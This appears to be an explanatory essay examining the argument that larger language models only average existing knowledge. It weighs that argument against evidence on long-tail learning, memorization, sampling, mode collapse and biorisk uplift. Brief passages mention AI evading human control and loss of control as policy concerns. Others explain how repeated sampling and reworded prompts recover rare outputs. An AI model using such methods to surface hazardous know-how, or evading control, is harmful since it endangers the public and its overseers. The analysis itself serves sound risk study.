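# Whether Larger General AI Models Are More Dangerous or Only Average What Is Already Known

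## The averaging argument and its four premises

A large language model is a program that learns to produce text and code by training on an enormous body of writing. Some people argue that such a model only blends what its sources already say, so it adds no dangerous know-how, however large it grows. Others think that dangerous abilities increase with general ability, sometimes without warning.

### How developers build a language model

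Developers break a very large collection of text into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model takes in a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for every token that might come next. An automatic procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token that came next in the text gets a higher probability. The procedure repeats this many times over the whole collection. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, describes the result as an approximation to the distribution of language given its context.

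At that point the model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Developers therefore train it further on curated pairs of instructions and responses and on the preferences of human raters. They also train it on tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or programs that must pass a test. These tasks matter to the dispute because the training signal is whether an attempt worked, which does not come from anything an author wrote.

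Companies then add standing instructions, search and other tools to the finished model to make a product, and these additions can change what the system can do. Lin gives the example of GeneGPT, which connected a language model to public genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a genomics benchmark, compared with 0.00 to 0.44 for language models without such tools.

### Capability, hazard, risk, scale and uplift

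People who call a model "dangerous" may mean several things. *Capability* is what a model can do when someone uses it fully, including tasks it normally refuses. *Hazard* is a capability's potential for serious harm. *Risk* is the likelihood and size of actual harm, which also depend on users, safeguards, access and defences. *Scale* is the size of a model and the amount of data and computation used to train it. *Uplift* is how much better people do a task with a model than with the tools they already had, usually the internet.

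A car illustrates the difference between scale, capability, hazard, risk and uplift. Its scale is the size of its engine and the material and work that went into building the car. Its top speed is a capability, even if a limiter holds it to 110 kilometres an hour. The hazard is the harm a crash at top speed could do. The risk is the harm the car will probably cause in practice, which depends on who has the keys, the limiter and the barriers along the road. Uplift is the time the driver saves over the bus he used to take. Because uplift depends on the alternative, a modest car gives more of it to someone who had to walk than a very fast car gives to someone who lives next to an express train station.

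### The argument

With these terms in place, the averaging argument runs as follows.

1. Training makes a model an average of its sources.
2. More scale and broader data bring the model closer to that average.
3. An average holds no know-how that every source lacked.
4. Only new know-how adds hazard.

Therefore larger general-purpose models, meaning models trained on broad data and usable for many kinds of task, add no hazard.

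The idea of an average makes the most sense when the sources give numbers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that AI systems consistently estimate this risk at about 10%, although human estimates vary widely. According to the paper, the figure plausibly reflects an average of what people have written, further shaped by alignment (the training meant to make models helpful and safe). Even here, averaging is an imperfect fit, because the more expensive and generally more capable models gave higher estimates. Know-how also differs from an opinion about a probability. Estimates of 5% and 15% average to 10%, but it is hard to say what the average of a brake manual and a gearbox manual would be. If a combined manual keeps the contents of both, its owner can repair more than someone who has only one of the originals.

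The argument needs premise 2, that growth shrinks a model's departures from the average, only because real models are imperfect. If every model were a perfect average, premises 1, 3 and 4 would settle the matter for models of any size. But a small model that blends its sources badly has missed much of what they contain, and a larger model that blends them better contains more of it. On the argument's own terms, then, a larger model may well hold more of the dangerous know-how that already exists in print. Only premise 4 keeps the argument from implying that hazard grows with size.

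### Three senses of "novel"

Premises 3 and 4 both turn on whether know-how is new, and know-how can be new in at least three ways.

| Sense of "novel" | Everyday case | Can a blend of sources supply it? | Can it add hazard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New to the world | A repair that nobody has worked out | No, if the model does nothing except blend | Yes |
| New to the user | A repair in a manual that the owner has never read | Yes, routinely | Yes, if the user could not easily have found or understood it elsewhere |
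| A new combination of known parts | A repair that needs one page from each of two manuals | Yes, if the model brings the two pages together | Yes, if bringing them together was the hard part |

Premise 3 is most plausible when "new" means new to the world, because a model that only blends its sources cannot contain what none of them contained. Premise 4 is most plausible when "new" means new to the user, because people can act only on what they can find and understand. Neither meaning supports both premises. If "new" means new to the world, premise 4 implies that published knowledge never makes anyone more dangerous, however little of it they had mastered before. If it means new to the user, premise 3 is false, because models routinely give people information they did not have. New combinations are also a problem for premise 3, because a model can put together two sources that each contain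 only half of something.

Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, a journalist's account, makes much the same distinction for biology. It says that language models "democratize competence" by combining more sources than a person could handle, whereas the novel organisms people fear would require biological design tools, which are specialised models trained on biological data. It adds that the distinction between the two kinds of model is starting to blur.

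Defenders of premise 4 can draw a better version of it from *Propaganda or Science*, a critique of the evidence on AI and bioterrorism by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn. Under its "principle of substitution", a model adds to the danger only if it supplies information that people could not get elsewhere "with only a little inconvenience". 1a3orn pairs this with a "blocker principle", which is to check whether a lack of information is what holds people back. For example, the chief obstacle to building an atomic bomb is getting refined uranium, and a better physics tutor does not remove it. In this form, premise 4 concerns how much easier the model makes things and whether that ease matters, rather than whether the know-how is new. Experiments can address this question about uplift.

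In the discussion under *Propaganda or Science*, an author of one of the studies it criticises, from the biosecurity group SecureBio, conceded that the study had no comparison group using a search engine. It therefore could not show that the open models of the day significantly raised the risk from non-experts. But the author rejected the idea that public information is harmless, arguing that models are useful because they act as "cheap domain experts" who answer the questions a beginner would otherwise take to a senior student. The author also asked sceptics whether they would bet that language models will have roughly no effect on pharmaceutical research over the next three to ten years. Someone who declines the bet has to explain why the same help would be worthless to a person with bad intentions. One possible explanation is the blocker principle, since a drug company already has the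 laboratories and materials that an attacker may lack.

Cost alone can matter, too. Lyric Jain, who runs a firm that counters disinformation, gave evidence to the inquiry behind the House of Lords' *Large Language Models and Generative AI* (2024). He estimated that Russia's campaign around the 2016 American election cost at least $10 million, and thought private individuals could now generate comparable material for $1,000. The comparison is loose, because the first figure covers a campaign and the second only its content. Still, far more people can now afford to try, even though nothing in the example is new to the world.

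### Three readings of "scale together"

The opposing claim, that hazard and general ability "scale together", is also imprecise, because it can refer to different sizes of one model family, all the models available at one time, or successive models over the years.

Developers train the small and large models in a family on similar data by the same method, so differences in their results come mainly from scale. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) describes "smooth general capability scaling". As scale grows, a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls predictably, and on average lower loss tends to go with better performance on other tasks. Because this trend is an average over many tasks, performance on a single dangerous task could still jump abruptly or not change at all.

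Comparing all models at one date does not isolate the effect of scale, because their developers also differ in other ways, including data, training methods and safeguards. The comparison may also include small specialised models that are more hazardous in their field than any large general model. Comparisons across years involve even more differences, because developers add tools and new kinds of training, and users learn what to ask.

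*Propaganda or Science* quotes two 2023 statements from the AI company Anthropic that show how easily claims about model size and claims about time can be confused. After biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours probing its models, the company reported "indications that the models are more capable as they get larger", which is a claim about size. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Congress that a "straightforward extrapolation" to the systems expected in two to three years suggested a substantial risk, which is a claim about time. 1a3orn complained that neither statement came with data an outsider could check.

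Premise 2 is about size and breadth, so comparing models within a single family tests it most directly. A rise in hazard over the years might come from new training methods or tools, in which case it would not refute premise 2. It would still disprove any prediction, based on the argument, that later models would be harmless.

### Who holds which part

No author is known to have made all four claims together. The argument is assembled from partial statements, some of them by people who would reject the rest.

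The most nearly complete version of the argument is a short comment by 1a3orn, *just one sophisticated open-source LLM could wipe out everyone*, whose title is the view it opposes. It cites research from September 2023, so it was written then or later. 1a3orn describes language models as "recapitulating" their training data and as unable to generalise far from it. One piece of evidence is that a model that has learned that A is B may fail to infer that B is A. 1a3orn concludes that models "mostly raise the floor of competence rather than generate new information". These claims cover premise 1 and much of premise 3. 1a3orn also cites the best models' inability to replace even junior software engineers, but this evidence is out of date, since models now write much of the code at the companies that build them.

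1a3orn does not discuss scale, and the comment counts against premise 4. 1a3orn grants that encyclopedias, the internet and public education all make it easier for bad actors to do harm, and instead defends openness by arguing that the good done by the great majority of users outweighs the harm done by a few. This is an argument about risk and benefit, and it is compatible with a real increase in hazard.

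Other people hold only parts of the argument. The AI researcher François Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024), called language models "a big curve fit to a very large dataset" that works by memorization and interpolation. This is close to premise 1, as is the writer Ted Chiang's image of a blurry JPEG of the web. In *Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs*, Howard, a machine-learning researcher, reports that models do badly when he asks them to design something people have not designed many times before. This is a weak form of premise 3, based on his experience and limited to the models he had tried. The stronger form, that models can only remix and never create knowledge, is so common that *Good Bings copy, great Bings steal* calls it an unexamined cliché that people use for false reassurance. Lin likewise lists "the average of the internet" among popular misconceptions.

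Premise 4 has its clearest support in policy circles. The US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology concluded in January 2024 that language models did not significantly raise the risk of a bioweapon because they "do not provide new information" beyond the internet. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) cite this finding with approval in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, goes further, saying experts had concluded that models neither introduce new capabilities for a biological attack nor significantly enhance existing ones. A model that introduces no new capabilities could still enhance existing ones, so the second claim needs its own evidence. The evidence ITIF cited concerned the models of that time.

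The House of Lords committee accepted the first half of that reasoning but rejected the second. It found that the most immediate security concerns came from making existing malicious activities easier, "rather than qualitatively new risks", but it still called language models a force multiplier. It expected minor to moderate impacts over the following three years.

The University of Bath's *Large language models are not an existential threat to humanity* (2025) reaches a reassuring conclusion without assuming that a model is an average of anything. It concerns emergent abilities, which are absent in smaller models, present in larger ones and not predictable from the smaller models' results. The researchers attribute these abilities to in-context learning, in which a model completes a task by following examples in its prompt. They infer that such abilities are neither inherently uncontrollable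 nor unpredictable. Their argument does not establish how much harm a person could do by directing those abilities.

None of these writers defends premise 2, but the argument needs it to get from a description of today's models to a forecast about larger ones.

### The opposing view

The best-known policy proposal based on the opposite forecast is *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). It proposed rules for "frontier AI", defined as highly capable general models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Its examples included helping a non-expert make new biological or chemical weapons, causing catastrophic harm through hacking, and evading human control. The weapons example involves two kinds of novelty, since the weapon would be new to the world and the skill would be new to the user.

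Anderljung and colleagues wrote that the models then in use did not yet appear to have capabilities this severe. They argued that regulators would be prudent to assume the next generation might, because dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and go undetected. They suggested the amount of computation used in training as a first filter, a measure that the computer scientist Sara Hooker later criticised. They excluded narrow models from the definition, even those that could be dangerous, reasoning that the harm from, for example, a model built to find toxic compounds is foreseeable and calls for more targeted rules.

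Bowman argued in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) that models become predictably more capable as developers invest more, while many important behaviours emerge unpredictably as a by-product. He also held that human performance on a task sets no upper limit on a model's performance, which would be strange if a model were an average of what humans had written. The House of Lords committee judged catastrophic harm unlikely within three years, but cautioned that there were no warning indicators for a rapid and uncontrollable escalation of capabilities.

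The view was still current in 2026. In a Lords debate that January, a speaker cited Amodei's warning that powerful AI might enable individuals to develop biological weapons capable of killing millions (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The speaker also quoted the UK AI Security Institute on models that behave in unintended ways, with an irreversible loss of control as the worst case. The averaging argument does not cover loss of control, which concerns what a model does and would remain a danger even if every fact in the model's weights were common knowledge.

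## Whether a language model learns an average

The first premise of the averaging argument is that training makes a model an average of its sources. The best-known support for this premise is a comparison by the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang in his New Yorker essay *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023).

### The blurry JPEG and the frozen concentrate

Chiang argued that ChatGPT treats the text of the web much as a JPEG treats an image. A JPEG saves space by discarding fine detail, which a computer estimates from what remains when it displays the picture. In his account, ChatGPT keeps much of the web's information but loses the exact wording, so a user only ever gets an approximation. Because the approximation is grammatical prose, readers may not notice that anything is missing, as they would with a blurred photograph.

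The comparison to a blurred photograph explains why a model can give the gist of a document it cannot quote, and why some of its errors sound as plausible as the facts around them. It also fits the argument that models only average what is already known. Blurring a photograph of a street adds no new cars, and small details such as number plates are lost first. If rare and dangerous know-how is like those details, the model has probably lost it.

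A week later, *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, offered a different analogy. It points out that a JPEG is meant to recreate one original, whereas many possible Wikipedia articles on a topic would be as good as the existing one. The post treats the existing article as a random draw from these possible articles. Training removes the randomness, as a juice maker removes water to make concentrate, and generating text adds the randomness back.

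The post also puts this in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given text exactly. Such a program can first describe a set of suitable texts and then pick out one member, which takes about log *m* bits if the set has *m* members. An ideal model would need only the description of the set and would choose a member at random. Its output would be one text from the set, with its own details, rather than a blend of them all.

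Computational Complexity accepts that no algorithm can find the ideal program, so real models will make mistakes. A commenter defended Chiang, arguing that the "original picture" could be the knowledge and grammar in the text instead of its exact wording, in which case ChatGPT does try to recreate it. The commenter has a point, since models do lose information, but losing some details is different from averaging them.

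### Two ways to score a prediction

Suppose half the sources say a repair takes 10 minutes and half say 20. What a program learns to predict depends on how its developers score its errors.

One common score is squared error, the square of the distance between the prediction and the answer. In this example the average squared error is

25 + (15 − prediction)²

The 25 comes from the disagreement among the sources, which no prediction can change. The program does best by predicting 15, which makes the second term zero. *Gaussian Joint Embeddings For Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) proves that under squared error, the best single prediction is always the mean of the answers that go with a given input. *Pointwise Metrics Mislead* (2026) notes that this mean can be a value with essentially no probability of being right, as in this example, where no source gives 15.

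Training a language model minimizes a different score, cross-entropy. The loss for each token is −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the model gives "10" and "20" a probability of one half each, its average loss is 0.69. If it gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the loss rises to 1.20. If it gives "15" a probability of 1, the loss is infinite, because "10" and "20" then have a probability of zero. In general, cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text, given the words so far. Training therefore pushes the model to learn both answers and how common each one is.

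The pseudonymous writer Gwern made the same point in reply to a 2024 essay in which Chiang said that models "take an average of the choices that other writers have made". In a comment quoted in the online discussion *why ai isnt going to make art*, Gwern asks what the average of the letters "a" and "b" would be. No letter lies halfway between them, so the program has to pick one and continue.

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) reports an experiment close to the 10-or-20 example. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, the models gave the correct solution 43.5% to 48.8% of the probability shared between the two. This was below 50% partly because the wrong solutions were slightly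 shorter. Among solutions of equal length, the figure was 46.7% to 49.3%. When the errors were random instead, the largest model gave the correct solution 59% of the probability, measured against every error that could have occurred, compared with the 50% expected from a model that only copied frequencies.

Krestnikov also trained models on correct solutions only, then compared the probability they gave each correct solution with the probability they gave a set of wrong ones absent from the training text. The smallest model gave the correct solutions 64.1% of the probability, and the largest gave them 99.7%. These models are tiny by current standards, but in this experiment the larger ones matched the training text more closely rather than moving toward a blend.

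### Two defences of "average"

A defender of premise 1 could still point out that a language model does average in one sense. The fifty-fifty prediction is the average of two sets of probabilities, one with everything on 10 and the other with everything on 20. But this kind of average preserves minority answers at a lower probability, whereas a numerical mean loses them.

The probabilities also depend on the context. If only one in a hundred people who write about brakes is a trained mechanic, a question in a mechanic's vocabulary still makes a mechanic's answer much more likely than 1%. *Resolving Multi-Modal Regression by Difference-Quotient-Based Clustering* (2026) explains that a program trained on squared error averages over groups of examples because it isn't told which group each example belongs to. Once it has that information, even this kind of program can learn each group's answer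 separately. The wording of a prompt can give a language model some of the same information.

The second defence is about the arithmetic inside the model. Still Water's *Why your AI outputs feel "average"* calls language models "averaging machines" because they represent words as points in a mathematical space and combine them by weighted sums, which are equivalent to averages. Models do compute many weighted averages, along with other operations, but these averages combine the words in the prompt, not what different authors said. In the post's example, the points for "Japan", "capital" and "Heian" lead the model to Kyoto, the capital in that period. This answer is specific and differs from Tokyo, which most texts would give as Japan's capital.

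### Temperature and repeated sampling

The model supplies probabilities, and a separate rule then selects the next token. The most important setting in that rule is temperature, written *T*. If the model gives option *i* the probability *pᵢ*, the rule selects it with probability

pᵢ^(1/T) ÷ (p₁^(1/T) + p₂^(1/T) + p₃^(1/T) + …)

The table shows the effect on three options, treating each as a single token.

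| Temperature | First option | Second option | Third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| 1 (the model's own probabilities) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Close to 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

At a temperature of 0.5, the rule squares the three probabilities to get 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, and divides each by their sum, 0.46. At temperatures close to 0, the model always selects the most likely token. Chatbots at low temperature therefore return the most common answer, which is one reason they can seem to return an average. If 60% of sources said 10 minutes and 40% said 20, a model at very low temperature would answer 10 every time, not the mean of 14.

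Users can also ask more than once. If a complete answer has a probability of 1% on each independent attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in 200 attempts is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Lowering the temperature can greatly reduce that chance. If the four possible answers have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.09 and 0.01 at a temperature of 1, a temperature of 0.5 reduces the last to about 0.02%, and the chance of seeing it in 200 attempts falls to about 4%.

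A rare answer is useful only to someone who can recognise it. A user who took the most frequent answer would discard it. Recognising it is easy when the answer is a program that either runs or fails, and hard when checking it takes weeks of laboratory work.

The same arithmetic matters to developers, because a model's typical answers are poor evidence about its rarest ones. A company may test a model on thousands of requests and then release it to users who send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each query would produce a given undesirable behaviour. They found that the highest probabilities in a sample grow predictably with the number of queries, which let them forecast behaviours, including dangerous assistance, for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested.

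### How later training narrows outputs

A language model's output is often far from bland before developers turn the model into an assistant. Gwern describes it as "wacky, bizarre, hilarious, or unexpected" and blames the chatbot style on later training. Lin also attributes bland answers mostly to product choices, including low temperature, standard instructions to the assistant and training that favours generic phrasing.

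Training on human preferences can narrow outputs even when the raters disagree. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that the standard methods greatly over-represent the majority's preference. If the original model gives two answers equally often and 60% of raters prefer the first, the tuned model's odds in favour of the first are (0.6 ÷ 0.4)^(1/β), where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour. With β at 0.1, the tuned model gives the first answer about 98% of the time. Raising the temperature to 2 increases the second answer's share to only about 12%. In *mode collapse*, Gwern complains that tuning makes the temperature setting useless for getting varied answers.

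Raters' tastes add to this narrowing. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that people tend to favour responses to which the original model already gave a high probability, even among equally correct responses. However, it also found that training on example responses can leave a model's outputs more varied than the human text they are meant to match, depending on the model and the data.

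Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced the loss of diversity through successive versions of Olmo 3, whose developers publish its intermediate stages. They collected 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The version trained to reason at length kept 38% of the original model's diversity, and the general assistant kept 34%. Versions that went straight to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, kept 93%. Rewards alone therefore probably don't explain the loss, although *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising reward is enough to narrow outputs. The reasoning version lost most of its diversity before reinforcement learning, when it learned from examples written by only two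 other models.

Some of the variety that disappeared was error. On a set of school mathematics problems, the original model was right on 56% of single attempts and the reasoning version on 93%. Yet given 16 attempts, every model found a correct answer to between 94% and 97% of the problems. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the models differed in reliability, not in knowledge. This kind of narrowing is no reason to think a model is less dangerous, because it makes a correct answer easier to get. On other tasks, the tuned models also lost variety among their correct answers, which might make an unusual solution harder to find.

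### The "Artificial Hivemind"

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) present the most prominent evidence that models give similar answers. They collected about 26,000 real questions with no single right answer and tested more than 70 models on 100 of them, taking 50 answers from each model to each question. To compare two answers, they converted each into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated a similarity score. Answers to unrelated questions score between 0.1 and 0.2.

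When one model answered the same question several times, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most compared it to a river.

These results are limited evidence about rare answers because, at each step, the main experiment dropped the least likely tokens, which together made up roughly the last tenth of the probability. An answer that depended on one of those tokens could never appear, however many samples the researchers took. A second experiment raised the temperature to 2 but also cut off unlikely tokens, and 61.2% of pairs still scored above 0.8.

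Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected to the comparison with unrelated questions because any two sensible answers to one question share a topic and vocabulary, so they will look alike by that standard. Using the original answers, they measured pairs that responded to the same question with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. The original study's pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains.

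The river also remained common, appearing in 80.5% of the 750 metaphors about time that Schaeffer and colleagues collected from 15 newer models, compared with 90.2% of the original study's answers that its researchers shared with them. Dozens of rarer comparisons made up the rest, although many came from models that listed several metaphors instead of choosing one. The river is among the oldest human metaphors for time, and neither study had a human comparison group, so nobody yet knows whether people would give more varied answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a small pilot with people but suspected that most of the "human" answers came from language models.

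A month later, *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) reported that the effect was generally present in 23 models across 13 languages. Its results on repetition within a single model held under several measures of similarity, including one based only on the words used. Current models therefore do seem to tend to repeat themselves, but how much they do so compared with human writers is still unknown.

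Some evidence could also support premise 2. Karouzos and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark in which larger models were often less varied than smaller ones. But a model can give more uniform answers either because it has lost alternatives or because it makes fewer mistakes, and counting distinct outputs cannot show which.

### Training on model output

Chiang expected models trained on other models' text to get worse, like photocopies of photocopies. He predicted that OpenAI would make every effort to keep text written by language models out of the training data for GPT-4, its next model. He also suggested judging a model by whether its maker would be willing to use its output to train a new one.

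According to *Technohybridism* (2026), Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that indiscriminate training on model-generated data makes the tails of the original distribution, its rarest content, disappear. Researchers call this model collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) traces it to several kinds of error that accumulate from one generation of models to the next. Sampling error is the easiest to see. If a model gives an answer with a probability of 1%, there is about a 37% chance that 100 of its outputs will not contain that answer. A new model trained only on those outputs would then have no way to recover it.

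Gerstgrasser and colleagues reported in 2024 that developers can avoid model collapse by adding model-written text to the original real text instead of replacing it. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes a continuing dispute, in which some researchers argue that this only delays collapse and that each generation of models may need fresh real data.

Model collapse is the clearest case of training that removes rare know-how, but it comes from repeatedly training models on other models' output, not from size or breadth. A larger model trained on the original documents can still learn from their rare passages. Chiang expected developers to avoid training on model output, but they now do it willingly. Olmo 3's reasoning version learned from about 2.3 million examples written by two other models, and its general assistant learned partly from GPT-4's output. That output was good enough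 by Chiang's test, which was whether developers would train on it. His worry still had some basis, since the reasoning version lost 62% of the original model's diversity when it was trained on the other models' examples.

### What a determined user can obtain

Lin argues that calling a language model the "average of the internet" confuses the distribution the model has learned with the samples people happen to see. The distribution includes rare patterns as well as common ones. As a test, Lin proposes changing the prompt and the sampling settings to see whether the output changes.

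Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors on 12 topics, using a plain request and five reworded ones. In one rewording, they told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. All five rewordings generally raised the measured diversity, and the strongest cut the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of classifiable answers. But the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, so the change may be partly in wording. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes another technique, verbalized sampling, in which the user asks the model for several answers with a probability for each and then draws one at random.

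Selecting among a model's outputs can matter as much as prompting. Lin cites Bennett Miller, who generated more than 100,000 images with an AI system for an exhibition and kept about 20. Lin also cites a study of more than four million artworks, in which average novelty fell among people who used AI, while the most novel work became more novel. Tools further extend what a model can do. On one test of questions about scientific papers, a system that could find and read the papers was right on 85.2% of the questions it chose to answer, compared with 73.8% for experts with full internet access. This measure leaves out unanswered questions, so the system may not have answered more questions correctly overall.

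These methods have limits. Karouzos and colleagues found that switching off a tuned model's written reasoning did not restore the diversity it lost in training, and they argue that changes made when the model is used cannot fully bring it back. Someone who can use only a heavily tuned chatbot may therefore struggle to get some answers the original model would have given. If the developer also releases the original model, users can sample from it instead.

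The bland answer a chatbot gives by default therefore does not limit what a determined user can get from the model. The homogeneity studies give good reason to worry that people who rely on chatbots will end up with similar ideas, but they mostly asked for mottos, metaphors and other things with many acceptable answers, where sameness is a fault. On a technical question with one right answer, a model that gives that answer every time is more useful to everyone who asks, including someone who means harm.

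## What larger models learn that smaller ones do not

Most experiments on model size show that larger models retain more of the rare material in their training text. This contradicts the second premise of the averaging argument, that more scale and broader data bring a model closer to the average of its sources. If that premise were right, larger models would lose more of the unusual material, including any rare and dangerous know-how. Some abilities also seem to appear suddenly as models grow, although researchers disagree about how real these jumps are.

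### Why rare knowledge comes last

Training lowers a model's average error across all its training text, so each pattern matters in proportion to how often it appears. Suppose a model has room to learn one more fact about cars. One fact appears 10,000 times and another appears 10 times, and knowing either reduces the error by the same amount each time it appears. Learning the common fact lowers the total error a thousand times as much, so the model should learn the rare one only if it has room for both.

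*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) describes this effect in neural networks generally. They learn common, easy patterns early in training and rare ones late, because frequent patterns dilute the signal from rare ones. Small models already handle the common patterns well, so a much larger model improves most on the long tail, the many facts and patterns that each appear rarely in the data. Hooker criticizes scaling for using a great deal of computation on a very small fraction of the data, but that fraction is the unusual material that, according to premise 2, a larger model would lose.

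*Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) reports a direct test. The researchers added examples of a task to the training text at different rates, then compared models of different sizes at points where they predicted ordinary text equally well. With 10 to 100 examples in each batch (the text a model processes before each update to its weights), models of all sizes improved in roughly the same way. With one example per batch, the smaller models stopped improving one after another while the larger ones kept learning. The larger models also did better on the rare task when all the models were trained with the same amount of computation.

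### Facts from the long tail

The best-known evidence on rare facts is *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, by Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022). For thousands of trivia questions, they counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer, such as "Dante" and "Florence". They tested BLOOM, a family of openly released models with 560 million to 176 billion parameters (another word for weights). The largest model correctly answered 25% of questions with about 10 relevant documents and more than 55% of those with about 10,000.

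To check that the documents caused the difference, Kandpal and colleagues trained one model on a large collection of web text and another on the same collection without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that had few. People who could read a background text did best on those questions, which suggests that they were not simply harder.

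Larger models did better on rare facts, but accuracy rose slowly with size. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, each tenfold increase in BLOOM's size added roughly the same number of percentage points to its accuracy. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated from this trend to estimate how many parameters a model would need for competitive accuracy on such questions. Their paper gives the estimate as a quadrillion in one passage and more than a quintillion in another. Even the lower figure is more than 5,000 times the size of the largest BLOOM model.

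These results also qualify Hooker's claim. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest BLOOM model was over four times as accurate as the smallest, so size helped a great deal with common facts too. Added size helps most with rare facts only once a model is large enough to have mastered the common ones.

*Predictable Confabulations* (2026), which combines model size and topic frequency in a single formula for factual recall, cites research on an effect that resembles averaging. In "knowledge overshadowing", a common fact makes it harder for a model to retrieve a related but rarer one. For example, a model might give the usual tyre pressure for a make of car when the user asked about an unusual version. This explains some confident errors about obscure subjects, but the BLOOM results show that failures on rare facts become less common as models get larger.

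### Memorised passages

A model can also learn passages word for word. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) gave models the beginning of a passage from their training data and checked whether they produced the next 50 tokens exactly. They mainly used GPT-Neo, a family of four models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, all trained on the same 825 gigabytes of text. Each tenfold increase in size raised the share of passages the models could complete by 19 percentage points.

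To check whether larger models were simply better at guessing how a passage continues, Carlini and colleagues gave the same passages to GPT-2 models, which OpenAI had trained on different text. A GPT-2 model completed about 6% of them, mostly number sequences and stock phrases. A GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%, so most of the difference was due to memorization.

Longer prompts also recovered more of the memorised text. The largest model completed 33% of passages when given 50 tokens of the original and 65% when given 450. Carlini and colleagues concluded that some memorised text appears only when the prompt is long enough, which makes it difficult to audit what a model has stored.

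These percentages overstate how much of an ordinary document a model can recite, because the researchers deliberately chose many passages that appeared repeatedly in the training data. Models rarely reproduced passages that appeared only a few times. But someone looking for dangerous know-how doesn't need the exact words, so the facts a model has learned are a better guide to its danger than the text it can recite.

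### How much a model can store

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure a model's storage directly by training hundreds of small models on random sequences. Random data has no patterns to learn, so a model can predict it only by memorising it. The models stored more as they received more data, up to a limit of about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling each parameter's numerical precision barely raised the limit.

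The exact figure depends on the method. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about 0.8 bits per parameter in a similar experiment with another family of models, and earlier work with invented facts found about 2. In all the set-ups, total storage grew roughly in proportion to model size.

Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold 3.6 gigabytes, or about one two-thousandth of the size of that text. Text is repetitive and compresses well, so the model can keep more of the content than this fraction suggests, but it still has to leave out a great deal. A model with ten times as many parameters would have ten times the capacity.

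This research supports half of premise 2. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorised details until they reached capacity, then began replacing them with general patterns. More data therefore pushes a model of fixed size away from individual sources and towards what they have in common. A larger model has room for more details and more general patterns. Developers usually increase size and data together, so the two effects work against each other.

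*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) measured factual knowledge in much newer models. Li wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, the hardest about subjects such as little-known institutions and rarely cited researchers. The answers were facts that a model could not work out by reasoning, such as the year an institution opened. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of size, which accounted for 91% of the variation.

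Part of this close fit comes from how Li chose the questions. He dropped any that a more capable reference model got wrong and a less capable one got right, which favours larger models. The trend is probably still real, since Kandpal and colleagues found the same pattern without that filter.

Li also compared models over time and found that, after adjusting for size, newer models stored no more obscure facts than older ones. By contrast, according to the Densing Law, the capability that developers can fit into each parameter doubles about every three and a half months, so a model with 7 billion parameters in 2026 can match one with 70 billion from 2023 on standard tests. Better training can make a small model reason well, but the model still needs parameters to store facts it cannot derive.

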